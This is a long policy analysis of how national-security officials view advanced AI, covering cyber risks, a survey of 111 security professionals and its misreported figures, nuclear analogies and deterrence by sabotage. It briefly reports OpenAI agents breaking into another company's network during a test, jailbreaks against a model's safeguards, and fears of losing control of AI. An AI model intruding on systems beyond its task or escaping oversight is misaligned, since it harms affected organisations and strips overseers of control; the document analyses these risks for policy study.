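A model can be dangerous without discovering new flaws. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, and a model that is good at writing exploits can then help them attack everyone who has not installed the patch. The Five Eyes agencies' advice on faster patching therefore makes sense even if Mythos never uncovers many unknown flaws.

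The agencies' timescale of "months" also fits estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. If the gap is three to eight months, anyone might be able to download a model with Mythos's skills some time between July and December 2026. The estimates are for models in general, so an unusually strong model could take longer to match. Theft could shorten the gap, and Mahmood says that no major AI company could stop a capable state from stealing its models.

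The July incident is stronger evidence than any of the quotations, because OpenAI's models got into a real company's network. But the break-in happened during an internal test, so it does not show what criminals could do with the public versions, whose safeguards may block such requests.

It is uncertain how far those safeguards can be trusted. Anthropic said that the American government, the British institute and outside organisations had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that removed all of them. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a narrower jailbreak within days of the release. Anthropic conceded that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

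None of this measures how often real attackers succeed, which also depends on their motives, their skill and what defenders do with the same tools. The evidence suggests a serious and growing danger, but Warner's claim, the most dramatic, still rests on one private conversation. Ratcliffe's nuclear language goes well beyond anything the government has published.

### Why few people dismissed the warnings

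Ratcliffe's description of AI as "akin to digital nuclear weapons" is at least as dramatic as most of what campaigners against superintelligence say, yet he seems to have escaped the label "doomer". Mahmood's proposal helps to explain why. He rejects the "safetyism" and "doomerism" of earlier policy, but says AI can already uncover thousands of flaws in supposedly secure infrastructure. He also warns that the potential for "large-scale malfunction" grows as AI agents take on more important work. This warning is close to a fear of losing control, but he treats it as a security problem and does not suggest slowing down.

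Officials could also check the danger themselves, as the NSA did when it ran Mythos against its own networks, whereas nobody can test a superintelligence because none exists. Governments already have agencies, budgets and laws for dealing with hackers, so a warning about AI hacking reaches people whose job is to act on it.

The proposed remedies probably mattered most to how the warnings were received. Patching software and giving defenders better AI costs the industry little, and some companies will profit from it. Ratcliffe could call AI a weapon and ask for more of it in the same speech. People who fear losing control of AI often want companies to stop or slow down, which gives opponents of those measures a strong reason to attack the warning.

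The danger of people using AI for cyberattacks and the danger of losing control of AI overlap more than the politics suggests. The OpenAI models that compromised another company's network in July did so without instructions from a human attacker. The senators' August letter asked for action against criminals and foreign adversaries and also against "risks posed by misalignment in the models themselves", meaning models pursuing aims their makers did not intend. A lawmaker who takes AI hacking seriously already accepts that models can break into systems faster than people can respond, which is much of what makes a loss of control dangerous.

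The claim that AI makes cyberattacks a much more urgent threat passes three of the four tests for being mainstream. Banks, Garbarino and Warner all make it, serving officials make it more forcefully than most former ones, and sceptics such as Moussouris argue about the technical details. It falls short on the fourth test, law. An executive order recognises the danger, but it created a voluntary framework and a later president could revoke it. Ball, Buchanan and Warner wanted a requirement for outside testing of the most capable models, but this has not yet become law.

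## A confidential survey of 111 security professionals

Officials who speak about AI in public are a small, self-selected group, so their statements are little evidence of what other officials think. On 2 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published the most direct evidence so far, a confidential survey of 111 current and former national security professionals. Most expected AI to match human ability within about a decade, and most saw a real chance that people would lose control of it. But IST's publicity overstated several results.

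### Who answered, and who paid

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others. The 111 people who finished, 16 of them in an interview, answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July. Most took 30 to 50 minutes and received $150. The team published only combined results and some unattributed quotations.

About 87% of respondents had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service, and the rest were academics and technical specialists from outside government. Among those with government service, 47% had worked for the Pentagon, 36% for the State Department, 33% for the Executive Office of the President and 21% for the intelligence agencies. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that many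 were still serving, according to Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped design the survey. The published results combine serving and former officials, so they describe the profession better than they describe the retired officials who sign letters and endorse books.

The sample is not random, and more than 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. A security professional who thinks AI is mostly hype was less likely to be invited and less likely to spend 40 minutes on the questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that they probably overrepresent people who see AI as an important issue. When they report that 72% hold a view, they mean about 80 of the 111 respondents, and the share in the whole security establishment could be quite different.

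The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey. The institute also worked with the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) project, which drew on workshops with more than 300 people. Jon Wolfsthal, who signed the 2025 statement, led that project for part of its duration.

There is little sign that the funder dictated the results. IST makes its authors solely responsible for their conclusions, and the survey asked about benefits as well as dangers. Some 78% of respondents picked cybersecurity and defence, and 73% picked intelligence analysis, among the areas where AI could help most. At the launch, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's national security work, asked for better AI tools for small defenders such as water utilities, detailed talks with China, and more use of existing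 executive powers, rather than a ban. The recruitment is a bigger reason for caution than the funding, because people who know a think tank that works on AI risk are likely to worry about that risk more than their colleagues do.

### Misuse first, then machines that outrun commanders

When asked to choose the three greatest threats AI poses to American national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI each drew 39%. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top, but that probably doesn't explain a 21-point lead.

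In their answers about warfare, respondents worried both about losing control of AI, as Richard Danzig had, and about moving too slowly, as the congressional commission on AI had. They ranked AI that speeds up operations beyond what commanders can control as the top military risk, and 62% put it in their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second on average, and rivals' AI eroding American superiority came third. Asked about gaps in American defences, respondents most often cited the speed of response to AI threats (59%). One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

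Of the respondents, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation with China, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk. In the written answers, some wanted to win the competition and others wanted to put resources into arms control, even if that meant giving up some capability. These results suggest that the profession is not uniformly hawkish.

### What they expect, and when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work. The median respondent's best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median guess for artificial superintelligence (ASI) was 2038, though twenty people said it would never follow. A few rejected the terms altogether. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote.

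The survey's most misreported result concerns loss of control. According to the full report, respondents estimated the probability that AI would be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and their median estimate was 33%. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology instead wrote that 33% of respondents expected this to happen.

Respondents were deeply split around the median, with a quarter putting the probability at 75% or more and another quarter at 15% or less. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, told the launch audience that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but these answers do not support that claim. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, was better supported, since 87% gave a probability of 10% or higher.

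Respondents considered mass death much less likely than loss of control. About 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. A majority put the probability of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. The catastrophe question covered a longer period than the one on loss of control and included deliberate attacks, so its estimates should have been higher if respondents thought that losing control usually ends in disaster. Most of them apparently imagine loss of control as something less drastic, such as systems that nobody can fully supervise or switch off but that do limited damage. Some wrote about human oversight slowly eroding as skills decline.

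The probabilities also deserve less trust than their precision suggests. To estimate dates, the team asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Seventeen people gave years in an impossible order, as if someone thought AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2035 but a 50% chance by 2030. The team kept these people's 50% estimates and discarded the other two. Since about one in seven experienced professionals made this error, a figure such as 33% is best read as substantial but highly uncertain.

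The answers are also slightly out of date. Respondents completed the survey after Anthropic announced Mythos but before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili was sure such incidents would have influenced the results. Even before that disclosure, none of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits online. Nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

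### What the 61% measures

The press release opened by claiming that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. To get this result, the team compared each person's estimate of the risk with their limit, the most risk they thought society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, the project's web page, traces the idea to the physicist Arthur Compton and the Manhattan Project calculation that Des Browne also cited.

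The 61% figure is based on comparing each respondent's estimate of the risk with the risk they would accept. A hypothetical respondent who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 3% and would accept no more than 0.5% counts towards it. If the same respondent would accept up to 4%, they would find the risk tolerable but still count, because respondents chose from ranges and both 3% and 4% fall between 1% and 5%. A respondent who thinks a catastrophe is 12% likely but would accept a 25% chance to stay ahead of China does not count, even though their estimate is four times as high.

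Only 56 of the 111 gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 61% is therefore the 34 people who put the risk in the same range as their limit or higher, a little under a third of all participants. Fewer than half of the 56 clearly thought the risk was too high, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues titled a chart in their appendix with the statement that most experts place the risk above their own threshold.

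Respondents disagreed widely about what risk of deaths was acceptable. The largest group, 35%, would accept only a chance below 1%, while 12% set the limit at 20% or higher. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The comparison is also flawed because the limit concerns danger from pursuing American leadership, while the estimate covers a catastrophe from anyone's AI, including a Chinese model or a terrorist's. Someone who mainly fears foreign AI could give an estimate well above the limit and still want the United States to go faster, so it would be a mistake to read the 61% as support for a pause.

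### Where respondents would draw lines

The team also asked which red lines respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command and control on its own | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
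| AI must not escalate an operation on its own | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The near-unanimity about nuclear decisions matches the Senate committee's language and the Biden–Xi statement. The two limits that Anthropic refused to drop, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, had the least support. The survey supports the March signers' view that neither limit is fringe, but only narrowly. Almost half of the respondents did not choose the line on surveillance, even though they are probably more worried about AI than their colleagues. The wording may partly explain this, since spying on citizens does not obviously lead to military escalation.

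Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear questions, half thought that the risks of putting AI into nuclear command and control outweigh the benefits, and 21% took a positive view. The most common worries were faulty warnings and people trusting a machine under time pressure, each of which appeared in 62% of top-three lists. One respondent wrote of language models that "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out". Two weeks after the institute published the survey, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because an analyst had not checked a language model's output.

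Respondents were less decided about the overall pace of development. Asked to choose between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. In their foreword, Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, describe the group as tilted towards caution, though the difference between the two sides is only three or four people. A clearer sign of caution is that only 10% would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind the leading companies are trying to build.

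Of those surveyed, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed. Yet respondents rated international coordination as the least effective way of reducing catastrophic risk, well behind testing models before use. They seem to want treaties without expecting much from them, as Pauline Neville-Jones did in the House of Lords.

### How 39 people became "93%"

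The specialist sections of the survey were optional and are the weakest statistically. 42 people answered on cybersecurity, 42 on nuclear weapons and 25 on chemical and biological weapons. In the smallest group, the 12% who thought AI would favour defence against such weapons were three people. The report describes the cyber group as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only 16% of all participants, about 18 people, gave cybersecurity as an area of expertise, so many of the 42 were probably specialists in something else.

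The institute told journalists that 93% of respondents favoured "mandatory regulations" to reduce cyber risks from AI. On the survey's web page, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that 93% favour "some regulatory standard", and the full report agrees. The figure combines three answers. About 15 people chose a mixture of federal baselines and rules for each sector, 13 chose standards for each sector, and 11 (26%) chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. Only the last option was described as mandatory. Others may well have had binding rules in mind, since a federal baseline could be compulsory, but a sector standard could also be voluntary guidance. Support for mandatory rules could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 93%.

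Journalists reported some of the results carefully. Cybersecurity Dive described the three-way split and called the survey a high-quality snapshot of the fears and expectations behind AI policy. Other coverage left out how small the groups behind the percentages were. The Russian article *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026) said in its headline that 85% of national security experts demand oversight of AI before deployment. That figure represented about 36 people, who had said that oversight should come before systems reach certain cyber abilities. At the launch, biosecurity adviser Melissa Hopkins said that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons. In the results, 33% thought so, and another 37% expected it within two or three years.

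The survey is still useful despite these limitations. The results for the whole group are more reliable than those for the specialists, and a finding such as 96% on nuclear decisions would hold up even if the sample were considerably biased. The smaller percentages show what some informed people think, but they are much less useful for measuring how common those views are.

### How other groups answered

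No other recent survey of security officials covers quite the same questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described theirs as the first unclassified survey of national security practitioners on AI, and the closest equivalents are about narrower subjects.

ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* describes an April 2026 poll of 105 federal technology and cybersecurity decision-makers, 79% of whom were very or extremely worried that adversaries would use AI to speed up attacks. More than half of their agencies had deployed or were trying out AI agents, but only 28% of respondents were highly confident of doing so securely. MeriTalk and the conference organiser Billington CyberSecurity surveyed 100 federal cyber professionals in July and August, and 90% said that attackers were adopting AI faster than defenders.

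Booz Allen sells technology services to the government, and companies that sell cyber defence paid for the MeriTalk research, so all the sponsors benefit from alarm. But their commercial interest differs from the Future of Life Institute's wish for regulation, and all three surveys found concern about AI-enabled attacks. In the IST cyber group, 57% expected AI to favour attackers. The agreement between the surveys makes it more likely that concern about AI hacking is common among government specialists, although it does not show that they are right.

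Military technology chiefs seem more frustrated with AI than afraid of it. IBM surveyed 600 chief information and technology officers in NATO and Five Eyes countries, and Black Engineer's *AI Takes Center Stage in Defense* reports that only 10% had achieved high success with AI so far. The report focused on adoption. People whose job is to make AI work on old systems may see loss of control as a remote problem. IST's respondents, most of whom deal with AI policy, may pay too little attention to how badly the tools often work.

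AI specialists gave higher estimates, but they were asked about a lower threshold of harm. In a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Their definition of catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas IST asked about 10 million deaths. A single very bad cyberattack might cause $100 billion in losses.

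The two groups' concerns are just as hard to compare. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks led the AI experts' top-three concerns with 26.8%, compared with 72% for misuse among the security professionals. But the experts chose from 24 categories, which spread their votes much more thinly. The comparison shows little more than that both groups put deliberate harm first.

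### Why the agreement stays private

IST concluded in its press release that the confidential answers showed a strong consensus for mandatory regulation, but that this had not led to broad public calls for it. The consensus is weaker than IST suggests, since it rests on the 93%. Shanahan and Reiner make a safer version of the point in the foreword, describing a gap between judgement and action. In their view, the profession has largely reached the right verdict, but its institutions have not acted on it.

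MIRI had described something similar when it said that officials praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in private and declined to comment in public. The survey is a rough check on that account, and the private views it found are milder than the book's. Most respondents put the chance of extinction below 1%, so it is unlikely that many quiet officials accept the book's thesis. Respondents do seem to agree that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, that someone independent should test AI systems, and that the government is not ready.

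The simplest explanation for their silence is that many still work for the government. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An officer who publicly demanded slower adoption would contradict written policy.

People also agree on a problem much more easily than on a remedy. The cyber group wanted rules but divided almost evenly among three kinds, and the whole group divided over speed and safety. It is hard to organise a letter to Congress around "some regulatory standard". The March letter about Anthropic attracted varied signers partly because it concerned one dispute and made specific requests.

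Some respondents may not feel qualified to speak. Several wrote that senior officials lack technical expertise and depend on industry, with no independent way to check companies' claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *annual report 2025* describes an exercise in which participants from AI companies kept looking to former senior officials to take decisive action, while the officials replied that industry had the experts. One bad-tempered exercise is weak evidence, but it illustrates how everyone can be worried while each person waits for someone better placed to say so.

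The same thing may happen inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). This is one departing employee's account, given while arguing that both companies behave irresponsibly.

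Respondents may not hold their private views very firmly. A confidential survey answer commits no one to anything, and someone who gives a 33% chance of losing control of AI may not have thought about it much. If people really believed that figure, more of them would probably resign or campaign, or at least favour safety over speed by more than three points. But people often fail to act on dangers they believe in, particularly when they can't see what they could do. Many respondents made this complaint, writing that no framework exists for turning a warning sign into a decision.

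IST could test some of these explanations by publishing the answers of serving and former officials separately, since it already has the data. If the two groups gave similar answers, the public warnings of former officials would be a fair guide to what their successors think but cannot say publicly. If former officials were much more worried, that would suggest that leaving government changes people's minds or that worried officials are more likely to leave.

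## The historical precedents officials cite

Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner introduced the Institute for Security and Technology's survey with two stories from the last century, one about the physicist Arthur Compton and one about the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall. Because nobody has yet built superintelligence, former officials often look for guidance in the atomic bomb, the space race and the arms treaties of the Cold War. They usually cite a precedent to support a particular remedy, but most of these episodes support more than one.

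### The Manhattan Project

The United States began its secret programme to build an atomic bomb in 1942, largely because it feared that Germany would get one first. It succeeded three years later and dropped two bombs on Japan.

People who cite the Manhattan Project mostly want the government to run a similar program for AI. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is separate from the AI commission of 2021, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Serving officials have also made the comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, an order by Donald Trump described the task as comparable to the original in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity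 and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

The history of the Manhattan Project is less encouraging. Another essay in Common Dreams argues that the German threat had largely subsided before the project was fully under way. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, but the work continued. The American lead was also short. Soviet spies were inside the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study in which Toby Ord draws on this spying to argue that nobody should put off safety work until just before building powerful AI, because the ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

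Shanahan and Reiner use the same project to argue for caution, as Des Browne did, and cite Compton's estimate of the odds that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But the physicists did not really balance a known risk against a benefit. Compton said in 1959 that they would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million, while Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later said there had never been a real possibility. AI researchers have no equations that could settle their question this way. That is a reason to worry, but it also means the survey's percentages are opinions rather than calculations.

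### Sputnik

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and alarmed Americans who had assumed their country was ahead. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. In 2021 the AI commission under Eric Schmidt and Robert Work proposed a second National Defense Education Act, hoping Congress would respond as it had to Sputnik without first needing a similar shock.

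Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the older, broader comparison with the space race to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then wrote, in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, that the contest over AI would matter at least as much as the space race. Booz Allen sells technology to the government, and Transformer argues that companies have spread the idea of a race partly to win contracts and avoid regulation.

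After Sputnik, many American politicians also wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the gap was in America's favour. Sputnik is therefore a good precedent for funding education, but not for trusting a rival's apparent lead. Anyone who invokes it for AI should first establish who is ahead, and by most accounts, including those of Chinese developers, the United States is.

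### Agreements between rivals

Officials who want talks with China or a treaty cite the later Cold War as a precedent. The superpowers set up a hotline, banned some nuclear tests and limited their missiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, committed most other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. Richard Danzig cited this record in 2018. In October 2023 Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated missile limits with Moscow as national security adviser, and Graham Allison, a former assistant defence secretary, cited it in *Foreign Affairs* when they urged Washington and Beijing to start talks on AI. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) describes the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as a sign of growing international agreement.

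A 2026 essay in the same magazine, which Minval Politika carries in Russian as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, questions how much the treaties achieved. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under intense American pressure. Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria, and Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. Luck also helped the superpowers avoid war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. This history suggests that an AI treaty would need a powerful state willing to enforce it. It does not refute Danzig, because inspections and treaties still made pressure easier to apply.

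In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, and Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If so, keeping a long lead over China would make it harder to negotiate a broad treaty with it. Narrow pledges like the one on nuclear launches are easier because they don't reduce the lead.

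Some analysts reject AI arms control altogether. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the power that AI could give a state, which is why the United States and China are both investing so heavily in it. Others want limits for the same reason. The two sides disagree mostly about whether a rival would keep its word.

### False alarms

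In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, on his website New Paradigms Forum, the former assistant secretary of state Christopher Ford argues that leaders are unlikely to let a computer decide on nuclear war. He names one exception, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand". It was apparently designed to launch the remaining missiles if sensors confirmed nuclear strikes on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the leadership.

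Petrov's story supports keeping people in charge. Perimeter could support the opposite argument, since a leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to fire in a hurry when an alarm sounds, but only if the sensors make no mistakes, and Petrov's did. He also had an independent reason to doubt the machine, whereas the officers preparing to board the Chinese ship in 2026 had only a report in a familiar format. Shanahan and Reiner apply the lesson more widely in the foreword to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey results. They note that policy keeps AI out of launch decisions while the armed forces add it to the sensing, warning and advice that come before them, and they want people to watch that boundary closely.

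### Andrew Marshall's warning

Andrew Marshall set up the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973 and led it until 2015. The office compared American and foreign military strength over decades and tried to spot changes that the rest of the Pentagon was missing. Shanahan and Reiner summarise his main lesson, in their own words, as a warning that the worst strategic error is "misjudging your own institution's capacity to adapt to a shift already underway". This fits the research his office paid for on the years between the world wars, when several armies acquired tanks, aircraft and radios but only some reorganised to use them well. France and Britain had more tanks than Germany in May 1940 but still lost the campaign.

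James Baker, who succeeded Marshall in 2015, has given a similar warning. He ran the office until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025 (Defense One, 2026). In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, which the government was then removing from federal service, to study competition with China and AI's effects on American institutions. Washington Technology's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes Baker's view that the country has "a tight time window to adapt" to a "civilizational" challenge. Baker has long experience of judging such shifts, but he now works for a company that benefits if people believe this one is enormous.

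Marshall's warning can justify almost any reform. Pete Hegseth could use it to defend giving three million people access to AI models, since slow adoption looks like a failure to adapt. Shanahan and Reiner use it to argue for better testing. They recall that when the Pentagon first used military AI, the algorithms failed where the data was worst and the stakes were highest. They say the government still cannot test these systems independently, and that adopting them faster won't fix that. Their reading fits the tank example better, because the French army's problem was not a shortage of tanks.

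### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Eric Schmidt has taken the nuclear precedent furthest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published four years after the AI commission reported, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. Alexandr Wang led Scale AI, a supplier to AI companies and the Pentagon, at the time. Two months before the paper appeared, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

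The name MAIM copies mutual assured destruction, in which two countries both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither dares to attack. In MAIM, the threat is to a rival's AI project instead of its cities. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if the United States were close to building superintelligence, China would feel threatened, because the Americans could use the system against China if they kept control of it, and it could endanger everyone if they lost control. China would therefore want to stop the project, perhaps by hacking into it and spoiling the training, or in the extreme case by bombing the data centre. Knowing this, the Americans would have little reason to spend a fortune on the project. The same reasoning would restrain China.

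A government that openly tried to win superintelligence for itself would therefore provoke attacks, so the proposal is an argument against a new Manhattan Project. It still allows for competition, and its other parts would strengthen American industry and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

There are several objections:

- **Nobody can see the moment to act.** A missile launch shows up on satellites and radar within minutes. Progress towards superintelligence happens inside a company's computers, so a rival would have to rely on spies and might strike too late, or strike a project that was nowhere near success.
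- **The penalty is small.** Nuclear retaliation would destroy a country, while sabotage would cost a project some money and time. The developers would probably have saved a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere.
- **Secret attacks make poor threats.** A spoiled training run can look like an ordinary engineering failure, in which case the victim does not learn that anyone is trying to deter it. An open attack sends a clear message, but the country receiving it may have nuclear weapons.
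- **Competition may be less stable than the Cold War was.** The columnist Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would deliberately strike a match, but provocation or an accident could still start the fire.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that the urge to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and that the sensible course is to add measures that make it less dangerous. The prediction is plausible, because states already sabotage each other's weapons programmes, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran showed. It is much less clear that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, since Iran's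 programme continued after Stuxnet.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), military planners have long considered a nuclear strike that would cripple the other side's arsenal. If better AI helped one country find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines, the rival could no longer count on being able to retaliate. An American hawk might take this as a reason to get ahead in AI, but it would also give Beijing a reason to attack American data centres early.

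### Five differences from the bomb

So much of this argument depends on nuclear weapons that it is worth asking how closely AI resembles them.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | The best chips, for now |
| Detecting cheating | Inspectors can measure the material | Large data centres are visible, copied files are not |
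| Civilian uses | A few, mainly electricity and medicine | Almost every industry |
| Harm so far | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No disaster on that scale |

Private ownership makes the treaties a poor model, because companies have commercial reasons to release what they build. But private ownership can also make control easier at home. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that, as with nuclear weapons, governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

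AI's range of civilian uses is a bigger obstacle to arms control. Under the "Atoms for Peace" plan of 1953, countries could have nuclear technology if they gave up using it for weapons. That bargain depended on being able to tell a power station from a bomb, but the same AI model can summarise legal documents and look for software flaws. The papers in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) therefore argue that traditional arms control is a bad fit for AI that matches human abilities. One alternative they propose is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones, though it would also need a way to tell them apart.

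The Foreign Affairs essay observes that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the essay, adds that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are remote from most people's lives and have not done large-scale damage. Visible harm may matter less than the essay suggests. The Baruch Plan failed within a few years of Hiroshima, and another two decades passed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, suggests that nuclear winter is a closer parallel than a nuclear attack. It warns that comparing AI with a sudden attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

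### Uranium, chips and model files

The remaining two differences, over scarce ingredients and detecting cheats, are easiest to judge by following one case through.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Power stations typically use uranium with 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons use about 90%. To raise the share, a country turns the uranium into a gas and spins it through thousands of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount that could make a bomb. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7 kilograms, of which around 3 typically stay behind in the waste, so each bomb takes roughly six tonnes. To check that countries are not diverting material, IAEA inspectors can weigh what enters and leaves a plant and test its surfaces for particles of highly enriched uranium.

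AI chips are the closest equivalent. The American bill to ban superintelligence would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. If each Nvidia H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40% of its advertised peak, 3,200 of them could do that many in three months. They would fit in one warehouse and use about as much electricity as a few thousand homes. David Feith's middle estimate of smuggling, which he gave to senators, was equal to 660,000 H100s, enough for about 200 such projects at once. Chips also give off no radiation. Training does not use them up, so the same 3,200 could start on another model the next day. Inspectors could detect the largest projects much more easily, because their data centres can need as much power as a city.

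The comparison with uranium fails once training ends. The trained model is a file of learned numbers. If there are a trillion of them, at one byte each, the file takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would cross a fast office connection in about 15 minutes. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. The copy works as well as the original, and running it takes about 16 chips, not thousands. The thief therefore has a finished product, unlike a country that steals a bomb design and still has to make the nuclear material.

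These figures suggest that chip limits can slow the building of new frontier models but can't contain models already leaked or released. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling computing power, accept both weaknesses of the comparison with uranium. In another study Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that governments could make an AI treaty no harder to check than the nuclear weapons agreements they have already handled, if they focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

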